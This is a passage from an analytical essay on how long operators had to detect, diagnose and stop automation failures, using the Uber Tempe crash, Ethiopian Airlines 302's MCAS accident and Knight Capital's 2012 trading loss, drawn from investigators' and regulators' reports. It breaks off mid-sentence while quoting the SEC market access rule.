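The operator's problem was detection. She was looking at something else for about 4.6 of the 5.6 seconds counted from the radar detection, or 2.9 of the 3.9 seconds counted from the end of the curve, which is fairer to her. Diagnosis and the decision to steer together took her about a second, or half that if the police are right about when she looked up. There is no sign that she was slow once she was looking.

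Uber had intended the operator and the software to make up for each other's weaknesses, but the timing made that impossible. On the idealised figures, an operator who wasn't watching would have had a tenth of a second to brake at full force, even if the software had sounded its alert the moment it identified the emergency. On the NTSB's figures, she would already have run out of time. The alert could have helped only if the software had identified the emergency much sooner.

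The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It linked her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. Uber's cameras filmed its operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed half of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

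About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had mainly recorded unusual events on a laptop, but the NTSB argued that a colleague in the passenger seat might have spotted the hazard and would have reminded the operator to watch the road. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

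### What a faster response would have achieved

The best evidence on this comes from Volvo's simulations of its own system, which Uber had switched off. Uber and Volvo said that Volvo's system could not run alongside Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. If the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

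In the 17 variations, the car slowed down enough for her to walk out of the way, without having to stop before it reached her path. The real car hit her slightly towards its passenger side, the side she was heading for, so a short delay might have been enough. The last moment when braking could have prevented the collision was therefore later than the one calculated from stopping distance.

The warning would have been less useful than the braking, and would have come about half a second before the NTSB's deadline and 1.4 seconds before the idealised one. The operator took 1.7 seconds to go from looking up to braking, and the impact came partway through that time.

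Volvo has an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Two sets of physical tests partly support the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, sent the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, showed a Volvo with the same generation of technology avoiding a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, slower than the car was travelling at Tempe. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, also said in Claims Journal (2018) that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

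Because it was dark, 17 out of 20 may not be the system's real chance of success. When the US motoring organisation AAA tested newer cars for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), their responses at night ranged from improved avoidance to a complete loss of detection, though these tests did not include the 2017 Volvo. A substantial reduction in impact speed seems likely, and complete avoidance somewhat less so.

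After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed, and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It then ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that this version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash. Braking started about 2 seconds before the software's own deadline for stopping. But Uber's engineers had studied this crash closely, so the result can't show how reliably the new version would have handled a different pedestrian.

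Uber also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's system running alongside its own. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. If that chime had sounded 3 seconds after the operator last looked away, she would have had about a second before the NTSB's deadline.

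The argument for suppression had been that braking hard for false alarms was also dangerous. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing suppression. But by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car can stop in about a third of the distance needed at Tempe.

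## Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019: a window of minutes

The two pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 noticed within seconds of take-off that something was wrong. About a minute later, software began using a motor to push the nose down. The pilots probably took 38 seconds to switch off the motor, and the plane crashed three minutes after that.

### Trim, MCAS and the cutout switches

A Boeing 737's tail has two kinds of movable surface that raise or lower the nose. The elevators are hinged panels along the rear edge of the larger stabiliser, and they move with the pilots' control columns. The stabiliser sets the aircraft's balance. If its position doesn't suit the aircraft's speed and loading, the pilots have to keep pulling or pushing on the column to hold the nose steady. Trimming means moving the stabiliser until that force is no longer needed. The stabiliser's position is measured in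 units from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, and flight 302 took off at 5.6.

An electric motor drives a long screw that moves the stabiliser. Each pilot can run the motor with switches on the control wheel, and the autopilot and flight control computers can run it too. The pilots can also turn a pair of trim wheels by hand. These pull cables connected to the screw, and moving the stabiliser one unit takes about 15 turns.

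Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) ran this motor. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle between the wing and the airflow, called the *angle of attack*, was already high. A wing stalls if this angle gets too high. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the measured angle passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser nose-down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them during any flight.

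Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any time with the electric trim switches. Five seconds after they let go, it started again if the sensor reading was still high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to balance each time. If they stopped short, the stabiliser was already too far nose-down when the next command began.

Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had disabled the interruption whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while pilots were pulling back.

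Two cutout switches behind the flap lever disconnect the motor. Moving either one to CUTOUT stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, so they have to trim with the hand wheels.

### The flight, second by second

The times below come from the final report of the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB). The third column gives the stabiliser setting, where a lower number means further nose-down.

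| Time (UTC) | Seconds from first MCAS command | Stabiliser (units) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | −76 | 5.6 | Left sensor reading starts to go wrong and soon reaches 74.5°, against about 15° on the right; the captain's column starts to vibrate, warning of a stall |
| 05:38:56 to 05:39:23 | −64 to −37 | 5.6 | Captain tries twice to engage the autopilot and asks what is going on; a third attempt succeeds |
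| 05:39:45 | −15 | 4.6 | Captain calls for the flaps to be retracted |
| 05:39:56 | −4 | 4.6 | Autopilot disconnects with the aircraft descending |
| 05:40:00 | 0 | 4.6 to 2.1 | First MCAS command, lasting 9 seconds; captain says they have a flight control problem |
| 05:40:14 | 14 | 2.3 | Captain trims nose-up for about 2 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | 22 | Falls to about 0.4 | Second MCAS command, which the captain's trim interrupts after about 7 seconds |
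| 05:40:28 | 28 | Back to 2.3 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:35 | 35 | – | First officer suggests the cutout switches; captain agrees |
| 05:40:38 | 38 | 2.3 | Pilots cut power to the trim motor |
| 05:40:43 | 43 | 2.3 | Third MCAS command; the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:21 | 81 | 2.3 | Speed passes the 340-knot limit; a warning sounds until the end of the flight |
| 05:41:49 to 05:41:54 | 109 to 114 | 2.3 | First officer tries to trim by hand and says it is not working |
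| 05:43:08 to 05:43:11 | 188 to 191 | 2.3 | Pilots restore power, try the autopilot and trim nose-up twice, briefly |
| 05:43:21 | 201 | 2.3 to 1.0 | Last MCAS command, lasting about 5 seconds |
| 05:43:44 | 224 | – | Recordings end, at about the moment of impact |

The 0.4 figure is an estimate based on the motor's speed under MCAS, 0.27 units a second. Investigators also had to infer the position of the cutout switches, because the flight recorder does not log it. At 05:40:43 the computer commanded nose-down trim and the stabiliser did not move, so at least one switch must have been at CUTOUT by then. The 2019 NTSB report, based on preliminary data, put the captain's first trim input about 3 seconds after the stabiliser stopped moving, but the EAIB's final times put it 5 seconds after.

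### How long the pilots had

The last effective moment came before the end of the recording, by which time the nose was more than 40 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at over 33,000 feet a minute. The final dive began with the last MCAS command, and within about eight seconds the nose had dropped to nearly 8 degrees below the horizon. Holding the electric trim switch during that command would have stopped it at once, so the last effective moment may have come a few seconds after 05:43:21. The exact moment is unknown, so the table gives the window to both times.

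| Clock starts at | To the last MCAS command | To the end of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fails, stall warning starts (05:38:44) | 4 min 37 s | 5 min |
| First MCAS command (05:40:00) | 3 min 21 s | 3 min 44 s |
| Pilots cut the power (05:40:38) | 2 min 43 s | 3 min 6 s |
| First officer says hand trim is not working (05:41:54) | 1 min 27 s | 1 min 50 s |
| Power is back on (05:43:11) | 10 s | 33 s |

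Measured from any of the first three starting points, the pilots had enough time to respond successfully. The captain's electric trim raised the stabiliser from about 0.4 to 2.3 units in 9 seconds, or 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 11 seconds of trimming would have returned it to 4.6 units, its position before MCAS acted. The correct setting changes with speed and flap position, so 4.6 is only a guide. But if the captain had kept trimming until about 05:40:48 and the pilots had then cut power to the trim motor within five seconds, before MCAS could start again, the aircraft would have been roughly in balance with MCAS disabled. This would have taken about 50 seconds from the first MCAS command, leaving a margin of two and a half minutes.

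The pilots did something only slightly different. They cut power to the stabiliser motor about a second after the captain stopped trimming, when the stabiliser was still more than 2 units too far nose-down, and so lost the quick way of moving it back.

### Why trimming by hand failed

With the stabiliser at 2.3 units, the pilots had to pull hard on their columns to stay level. They averaged 94 pounds (43 kilograms) of force for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both of them pulled and sank when only one did. Pulling made it harder to do anything else that needed their hands or attention, including calling air traffic control, setting a new altitude and turning the trim wheel.

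Moving the stabiliser back up by 2.3 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel. At one turn a second, the first officer would have had to leave the captain pulling alone for more than half a minute. He tried for about five seconds. The cockpit recorder picked up a click like the sound of the wheel's handle folding out at 05:41:49, and at 05:41:54 he said it wasn't working. The captain then asked him to go back to pulling.

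The most likely explanation is that the aircraft was flying too fast. The force of the air on the tail grows roughly with the square of the speed, and the pilot turning the wheel has to work against it. The EAIB accepts that the wheel can be harder to turn in some flight conditions. The aircraft was flying at 267 knots when MCAS first acted, 332 knots when the pilots cut the power and 360 to 375 knots around the time the first officer tried the wheel. The force on the tail would therefore have risen by about 55 per cent in the first 38 seconds and by another 18 to 28 per cent before he tried to trim by hand. Pulling on the columns probably made the wheel even harder to turn, because the deflected elevators also loaded the screw that moves the stabiliser.

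This accident is a real example of a pattern in the reliability models, in which delay makes the stop slower. The pilots tried the wheel 71 seconds after cutting the power, and it was probably getting harder to turn for much of that time. The transcript doesn't show whether the first officer couldn't turn it at all or turned it too slowly to feel any effect.

The aircraft gained speed because the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The bad sensor reading also affected the speed shown on the captain's side, so the flight management computer received two speeds that disagreed and stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The pilots got no alert about this. They could have moved the thrust levers themselves. Both called out the speed when the overspeed warning started, but the transcript doesn't show either of them asking to reduce power. The captain's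 speed display also read more than 20 knots too low.

It isn't clear why the pilots restored the power at 05:43:08. They may have wanted electric trim, or the autopilot, which they tried to engage a few seconds later. The autopilot won't engage if a pilot is putting more than 5 pounds of force on the column, and they were pulling with almost 100. Ten seconds of electric trim would have moved the stabiliser by about 2 units, but the two inputs they made were too short to have much effect.

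Detection and diagnosis took at most 35 of the 201 seconds between the first and last MCAS commands. One second after MCAS first acted, the captain said they had a flight control problem, though he may have been reacting to the autopilot disconnecting and the descent that followed. The pilots spent the other 166 seconds on actuation, which they never completed. They had worked out how to stop MCAS, but not that they needed to restore the aircraft's balance first.

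### The same fault on two Lion Air flights

Less than five months earlier, two crews at the Indonesian airline Lion Air had faced the same fault on consecutive flights of the same 737 MAX. On both flights the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, the left column vibrated from take-off, and MCAS began to act once the crew had retracted the flaps. The first crew landed, but the next flight, Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB's account of these flights draws on the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report and doesn't give clock times.

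| | Lion Air, preceding flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS commands that moved the stabiliser | Several | More than 20 | Three |
| Pilots' electric trim | Countered the commands | Countered each command until the last few | Only partly countered the first command |
| Cutout switches | Used, reversed, then used again | Apparently not used | Used after 38 seconds, then reversed |
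| Trimming by hand | Worked until landing | – | Failed |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

The crew of the preceding flight noticed after several commands that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain moved the switches to CUTOUT. He switched the power back on, but the trouble returned almost immediately, so he cut it again. The crew then flew to their destination using the hand wheel. Because they had been countering MCAS with electric trim, their aircraft was probably close to balance when they cut the power, which would explain why the wheel worked for them and not for the Ethiopian crew. They may also have been flying more slowly, but the NTSB doesn't give their speed.

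The Lion Air 610 crew had more than eight minutes to stop MCAS because they kept limiting its effect. After the second MCAS command they extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive because it worked only with the flaps up. They then retracted the flaps, and over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement with electric trim, except for the last few, which they only partly reversed. MCAS and the pilots were both still moving the stabiliser, so the crew can't have left the cutout switches at CUTOUT during that time.

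Flight 610 was therefore a failure of diagnosis. The crew repeatedly countered the nose-down trim but didn't use the switches that would have stopped it, even though they had more than twice as long as the Ethiopian crew. One likely reason is that nobody had told them about MCAS, which Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes as largely unknown before the Flight 610 accident.

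After the preceding flight landed, its captain reported speed and altitude disagreement alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the automatic trim or the cutout switches, so the diagnosis that had saved his flight may never have reached the next crew.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the stabiliser when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The label meant that the failure should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. The classification determines the safety requirements that the equipment, procedures and training have to meet.

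The classification depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column by trimming. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, in which they hold the column firmly, turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle, move the switches to CUTOUT and trim by hand. Boeing took these assumptions from guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the aircraft, and used them for all its models.

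The passage of FAA guidance that the NTSB quotes doesn't define "immediate" in seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser about a quarter of a unit per second, so a pilot who started trimming after two seconds would have had to correct about half a unit. The Ethiopian captain started after 14 seconds, by which time MCAS had finished its first command and moved the stabiliser 2.5 units.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering flight simulator. It made the stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. After Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the assessment and kept the same classification.

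These tests were weak because Boeing simulated only the stabilizer movement and not the sensor failure behind it. A false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stall warning and the alerts about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. The Ethiopian crew's control column vibrated for 76 seconds before MCAS activated, and ground-proximity warnings sounded during the first two MCAS commands. Boeing's pilots experienced none of these warnings. They may also have expected a fault, and researchers try to measure the effect of that expectation by surprising pilots in simulators.

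The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately consider how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Announcing the report, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews experienced. He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations:

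- Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response, taking every alert that could sound into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Require the same of the manufacturers of all other US-certified transport aircraft.
- Tell other countries' regulators about the problem and encourage them to check their own processes.
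- Develop tools and methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to dangerous failures.
- Write those tools into the certification rules and guidance.
- Develop design standards for systems that help pilots diagnose a failure and show them which action comes first.
- Require such systems on transport aircraft.

None of them sets a maximum response time. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to find out how long pilots actually take and why.

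### What changed after each crash

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on false angle-of-attack readings. It described the signs, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to follow the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the stabiliser trim switches at CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. It added that they could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches. The EAIB found that Ethiopian Airlines had added the directive to its flight manual that month. According to Aviation Week, regulators around the world ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions to pilots but did not require formal training in them.

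The Ethiopian captain had 8,122 flying hours and had passed his last simulator check four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer, who had 361 hours, suggested using the cutout switches. The written instructions may well have helped him find the right switches in 35 seconds, but reading them gave neither pilot any practice at trimming before using the switches, or at turning the trim wheel at high speed.

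After the Ethiopian crash, regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing changed it (Flightradar24, *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*). The revised MCAS compares the two sensors, doesn't act if they disagree, and moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading. Boeing also revised the pilots' procedures and training. With the new software, a single faulty sensor should no longer trigger the repeated commands that both crews fought, so pilots should not have to respond quickly to this fault.

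### The dispute over the crew's part

In its final report, published in December 2022, the EAIB concluded that the aircraft crashed because a single faulty sensor triggered repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which put it into an "unrecoverable" dive, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, stressed that nothing had been wrong before take-off, the state news agency ENA (2022) reported.

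The NTSB took part in the investigation because Boeing designed and built the aircraft in the United States. It sent comments on the draft report in March 2022 and published them itself when the EAIB left them out of the final version (NTSB, 2022). The NTSB did not dispute that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that "appropriate crew management of the event" (quoted in Aviation Week), following the procedures of the time, would have let the pilots recover.

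France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took a similar view. Its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023) called for a fuller account and analysis of the crew's performance. The heading of the BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists damage to the sensor, inappropriate crew actions, MCAS activation and loss of control, in that order.

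The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. The EAIB's team walked the runway and its edges and found neither bird remains nor pieces of the vane. It pointed to earlier electrical faults on the aircraft and criticised the sensor manufacturer for not examining electrical causes. The EAIB also faulted the lack of information about MCAS for pilots. The NTSB called this criticism misleading because Boeing had sent the information to all operators of the aircraft four months before the crash.

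Assessments of the crew's performance depend partly on which period is considered. After the first MCAS command, the pilots had a little over three minutes and spent most of it trying to hold the aircraft level. The French and American criticism also covers the 76 seconds before that command. During those seconds, the stall warning was active and the left and right airspeed readings disagreed, but the captain tried to engage the autopilot three times and asked for the flaps up. The transcript contains no call for a checklist, whereas the crew of the preceding Lion Air flight reported working through three, including the one for unreliable airspeed.

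If the crew had reduced thrust during those 76 seconds, the trim wheel would probably have been easier to turn when they needed it, and if they had left the flaps extended, MCAS would not have activated. The EAIB report discusses the crew's communication, awareness and decisions in only two or three of its more than 300 pages, so it leaves the questions raised by the NTSB and the BEA largely unexamined.

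The NTSB is probably right that the pilots could have recovered when MCAS first acted, since the timings allowed enough time and one Lion Air crew had dealt with the same fault. But that doesn't show that most crews would have recovered. The NTSB's own 2019 report gives strong reason to doubt it, because it found that simultaneous alerts can delay pilots' responses or lead them to act in the wrong order. The Ethiopian pilots had been told about the fault in writing and still took the right steps in an order that left them without a working way to trim.

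## Knight Capital, 2012: losses that grew for 45 minutes

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and the eventual loss grew for as long as this went on. Knight's staff had no single deadline for stopping it, unlike the Ethiopian pilots, who had a last moment at which they could have saved the aircraft, although nobody can time that moment to the second.

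The fullest account is the SEC's October 2013 order, which Knight consented to in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings. The order explains the fault in detail but gives few clock times.

### How discontinued code began trading

Knight traded for itself and for other brokers' customers, and generally accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. An *order router* called SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's software and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues to fill them. A parent order for 500 shares might go out as five child orders of 100.

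A router that works this way has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops when the order is filled. An old feature of SMARS called Power Peg had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had bought, but nothing was calling it.

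In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) prepared a programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the old code was removed, "yes" would activate the new code instead.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

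### The morning of 1 August

Market data fill some of the gaps in the SEC's timeline. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced compared the NYSE's trading volume that morning with its average over the previous seven days in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. Nanex, a market-data firm, studied the pattern of the trades, and Durden, who writes for the financial blog ZeroHedge, republished its analysis. All times are Eastern.

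| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8:01 | First automated e-mail reports the error "Power Peg disabled"; 97 arrive before the market opens | SEC |
| 9:30 | Market opens and the eighth server starts sending unwanted orders; senior staff see large positions building up | SEC |
| Third minute of trading | NYSE volume is 116 per cent above its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
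| "Within minutes" of the open | The NYSE contacts Knight | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| 9:48 and 9:52 | Trading drops suddenly, then resumes | Durden |
| Not recorded | Staff remove the new code from the seven healthy servers | SEC |
| 9:58 | NYSE volume peaks at about six times its recent average | Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |
| Just before 10:00 | The unusual trading pattern ends, on Nanex's reading | Durden |
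| About 10:15 | End of the 45 minutes in the SEC's account; NYSE volume is close to normal | SEC, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues |

Nanex thought Knight had released its own test software by mistake, but the SEC's findings later superseded that explanation. Nanex also guessed that the drops at 9:48 and 9:52 were system restarts. That is plausible, but the SEC doesn't mention any restarts.

The sources also disagree about when the unwanted trading ended. The volume figures suggest that most of it was over soon after 9:58 and that some may have continued until about 10:15. The faulty period therefore lasted between 30 and 45 minutes, depending on whether you count until most of the trading stopped or until all of it did.

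By then Power Peg had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is almost 1.9 million shares per order, and an average of about 1,500 trades a second over 45 minutes.

### Which stage used up the time

Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that senior staff at Knight saw the positions at the open and that some employees sent alarmed messages to managers in the first minutes. Outside the firm, Nanex's monitoring software raised alarms on hundreds of stocks from 9:30, and several of them were trading more than 100 times a second, according to *Nanex: Speed Kills* (2012).

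If detection took a generous five minutes, diagnosis and attempted repairs took up to 40 of the 45 minutes, or 25 of 30 on the shorter count. This division is rough because the SEC's order gives no minute-by-minute split. It also doesn't specify which action finally stopped the trading orders or how long that action took, so actuation can't be separated from diagnosis.

Knight's staff could see unwanted shares building up in the "33 Account" but couldn't quickly tell why, because the account temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. Their main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures were wrong that morning. It raised no alarms and didn't display the accounts' limits, so only someone who knew a limit by heart could tell that an account had exceeded it.

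Another part of Knight's software had detected that the customers' orders were already complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. Like the photocell in the packing hall, it wasn't connected to anything that could stop the problem it had detected.

Knight could have stopped the harm without knowing its cause by disconnecting the router from the market. Instead, the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept sending orders. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. In the SEC's view, the technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

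Traders at other firms were baffled that nobody had stopped the system sooner. David Lauer, a former high-speed trader, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that even a delay of a minute or two would have surprised him. He and the other outsiders spoke days after the event, without knowing what Knight's staff had seen or what switches they had.

Disconnecting the router, which handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, would have cost Knight money, but little compared with the loss. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gives the firm's revenue for the previous quarter as $289 million, or $4.6 million a day over about 63 trading days. Knight was losing that much every 27 seconds on average, so shutting down the entire firm for the day would have been cheaper than searching for another half-minute. Nobody in the office could have calculated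 this at the time, because the monitoring tool was running late and Knight hadn't yet sold the shares. A shutdown rule written in advance would have made the calculation unnecessary.

### The repair that spread the fault

At some point the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had begun on the first day of the new programme, and going back to the previous version is a common response when a software update seems to have gone wrong.

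On those seven servers, however, the previous version included Power Peg. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code to respond to it, the flag now activated Power Peg on all eight servers instead of one. The SEC doesn't give the time of the removal or the number of orders that reached Power Peg because of it. If the router shared new orders evenly among its servers, Power Peg would have received eight times as many as before. Volume on the NYSE kept climbing until 9:58, which fits a removal some minutes earlier but doesn't prove one.

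Restoring the old version would probably have been safe if someone had also cleared the flag, but that required knowing what the flag used to do, which was the missing part of the diagnosis.

In the reliability models, this kind of error counts towards P_c, the chance of making a mistake despite having enough time, and means that the action fails. Removing the code did more damage than a failure would have, because it increased the rate of harm by making more servers send unwanted orders, and it used up minutes. Undoing a recent change is a safe way to stop a system only if that change caused the fault and the earlier version still works, whereas cutting the connection to the market doesn't depend on either condition.

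The Ethiopian crew made a similar mistake when they cut power to the trim motor before rebalancing the aircraft. Unlike Knight's staff, they had identified the source of the problem.

### What each minute cost

Popper put the loss at about $10 million a minute. On 2 August Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had sold the whole unwanted position at a pre-tax loss of about $440 million. In its third-quarter results (2012), Knight raised this to $461.1 million, including related costs. Trading losses made up $457.6 million of that, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. This is $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, or about $15 million a minute if nearly all the trading took place in the first 30 minutes.

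Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales added up to a gross position of $6.65 billion. The table shows what would have happened if positions and losses had grown at a constant rate for 45 minutes.

| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 2 minutes | $300 million | $20 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
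| 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| 30 minutes | $4.4 billion | $305 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $458 million |

If the staff had disconnected the router five minutes after the open, they would have prevented almost nine-tenths of the loss. An early stop would probably have saved even more than the table suggests, because the unwanted trading started slowly. In the first minute, NYSE volume was only 12 per cent above its average. That percentage looks small partly because normal volume tends to be heavy at the open, but the later peak was so much higher that the unwanted trading must have sped up.

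Large positions also cost more per share to close. Knight's own buying and selling moved prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. According to Popper, the losses seem to have arisen when Knight resold shares it had bought at inflated prices. The $10 million a minute is therefore an average, and Knight could not have seen that amount leaving the firm each minute.

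If Knight's response is measured until the harm stopped, it ended when the firm had sold the shares, not at 10:15. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs had agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

The stock exchanges' safeguards recovered little of Knight's losses. Reuters' *NYSE says reviewing trades in 148 symbols* (2012) reports that the NYSE reviewed trades in 148 stocks made between 9:30 and 10:15, and that circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too sharply, halted trading in five of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012) reports that the exchange then cancelled trades in only six companies' shares, and only those at prices at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, credited the circuit breakers with helping to limit the impact,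 in a statement summarised by the law firm CMS (2012). They may have done so for other investors, but a circuit breaker responds to the price of a single stock, so halting five stocks left Knight's router free to trade about 150 others.

### What an automatic trip would have done

Knight had a $2 million limit on the gross position in the 33 Account, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in 0.8 seconds, before anyone could have read the number on a screen. Even at a hundredth of that pace, they would have passed it in 81 seconds. An automatic stop tied to the limit would have ended the episode with a loss of perhaps $140,000, assuming the loss was the same share of the position as it actually was.

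A $2 million limit might also have stopped trading on ordinary days. The account held positions from several sources, and the SEC doesn't report how often it normally exceeded that amount. A firm whose trading stopped needlessly every week would soon raise the limit or disable the automatic stop.

But even a far looser limit would have prevented most of the loss. On 6 August, after investors had put $400 million into Knight, its broker-dealer subsidiary had more than $300 million of capital above the regulatory minimum, according to a company statement carried by Mondo Visione, a financial news service. If Knight had limited unwanted positions to $300 million, 150 times the limit on the account, the router would have reached that limit in about two minutes and the loss would have been around $20 million, less than 5 per cent of the real one.

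The trip would have had to act on orders before they left the firm. PMON tracked trades after they happened and fell behind in heavy trading, so a trip that relied on it would have been late when Knight needed it. Knight's position limits for its trading groups also did not count orders it had sent that were not yet filled.

Thomas Joyce, Knight's chief executive, had a different objection to kill switches operated by the exchanges. He said they might shut down all of a firm's trading when only one area had a problem, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Knuckleheads” in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. This is a fair objection to switches that cut off the whole firm, but not to a switch that cuts off one router. On 1 August, even a switch that stopped all of Knight's trading would have been worth using. Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent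 Future Trading Knightmares*, reported that exchanges in the United States and Europe were working on such safeguards by December 2012.

### The market access rule

The SEC had already required firms to have something like this trip. It adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, a year before the accident. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) justifies the rule partly with the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Knight's router traded about half as many shares per second as this algorithm, but for more than 20 times as long.

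The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to do the following, among other things:

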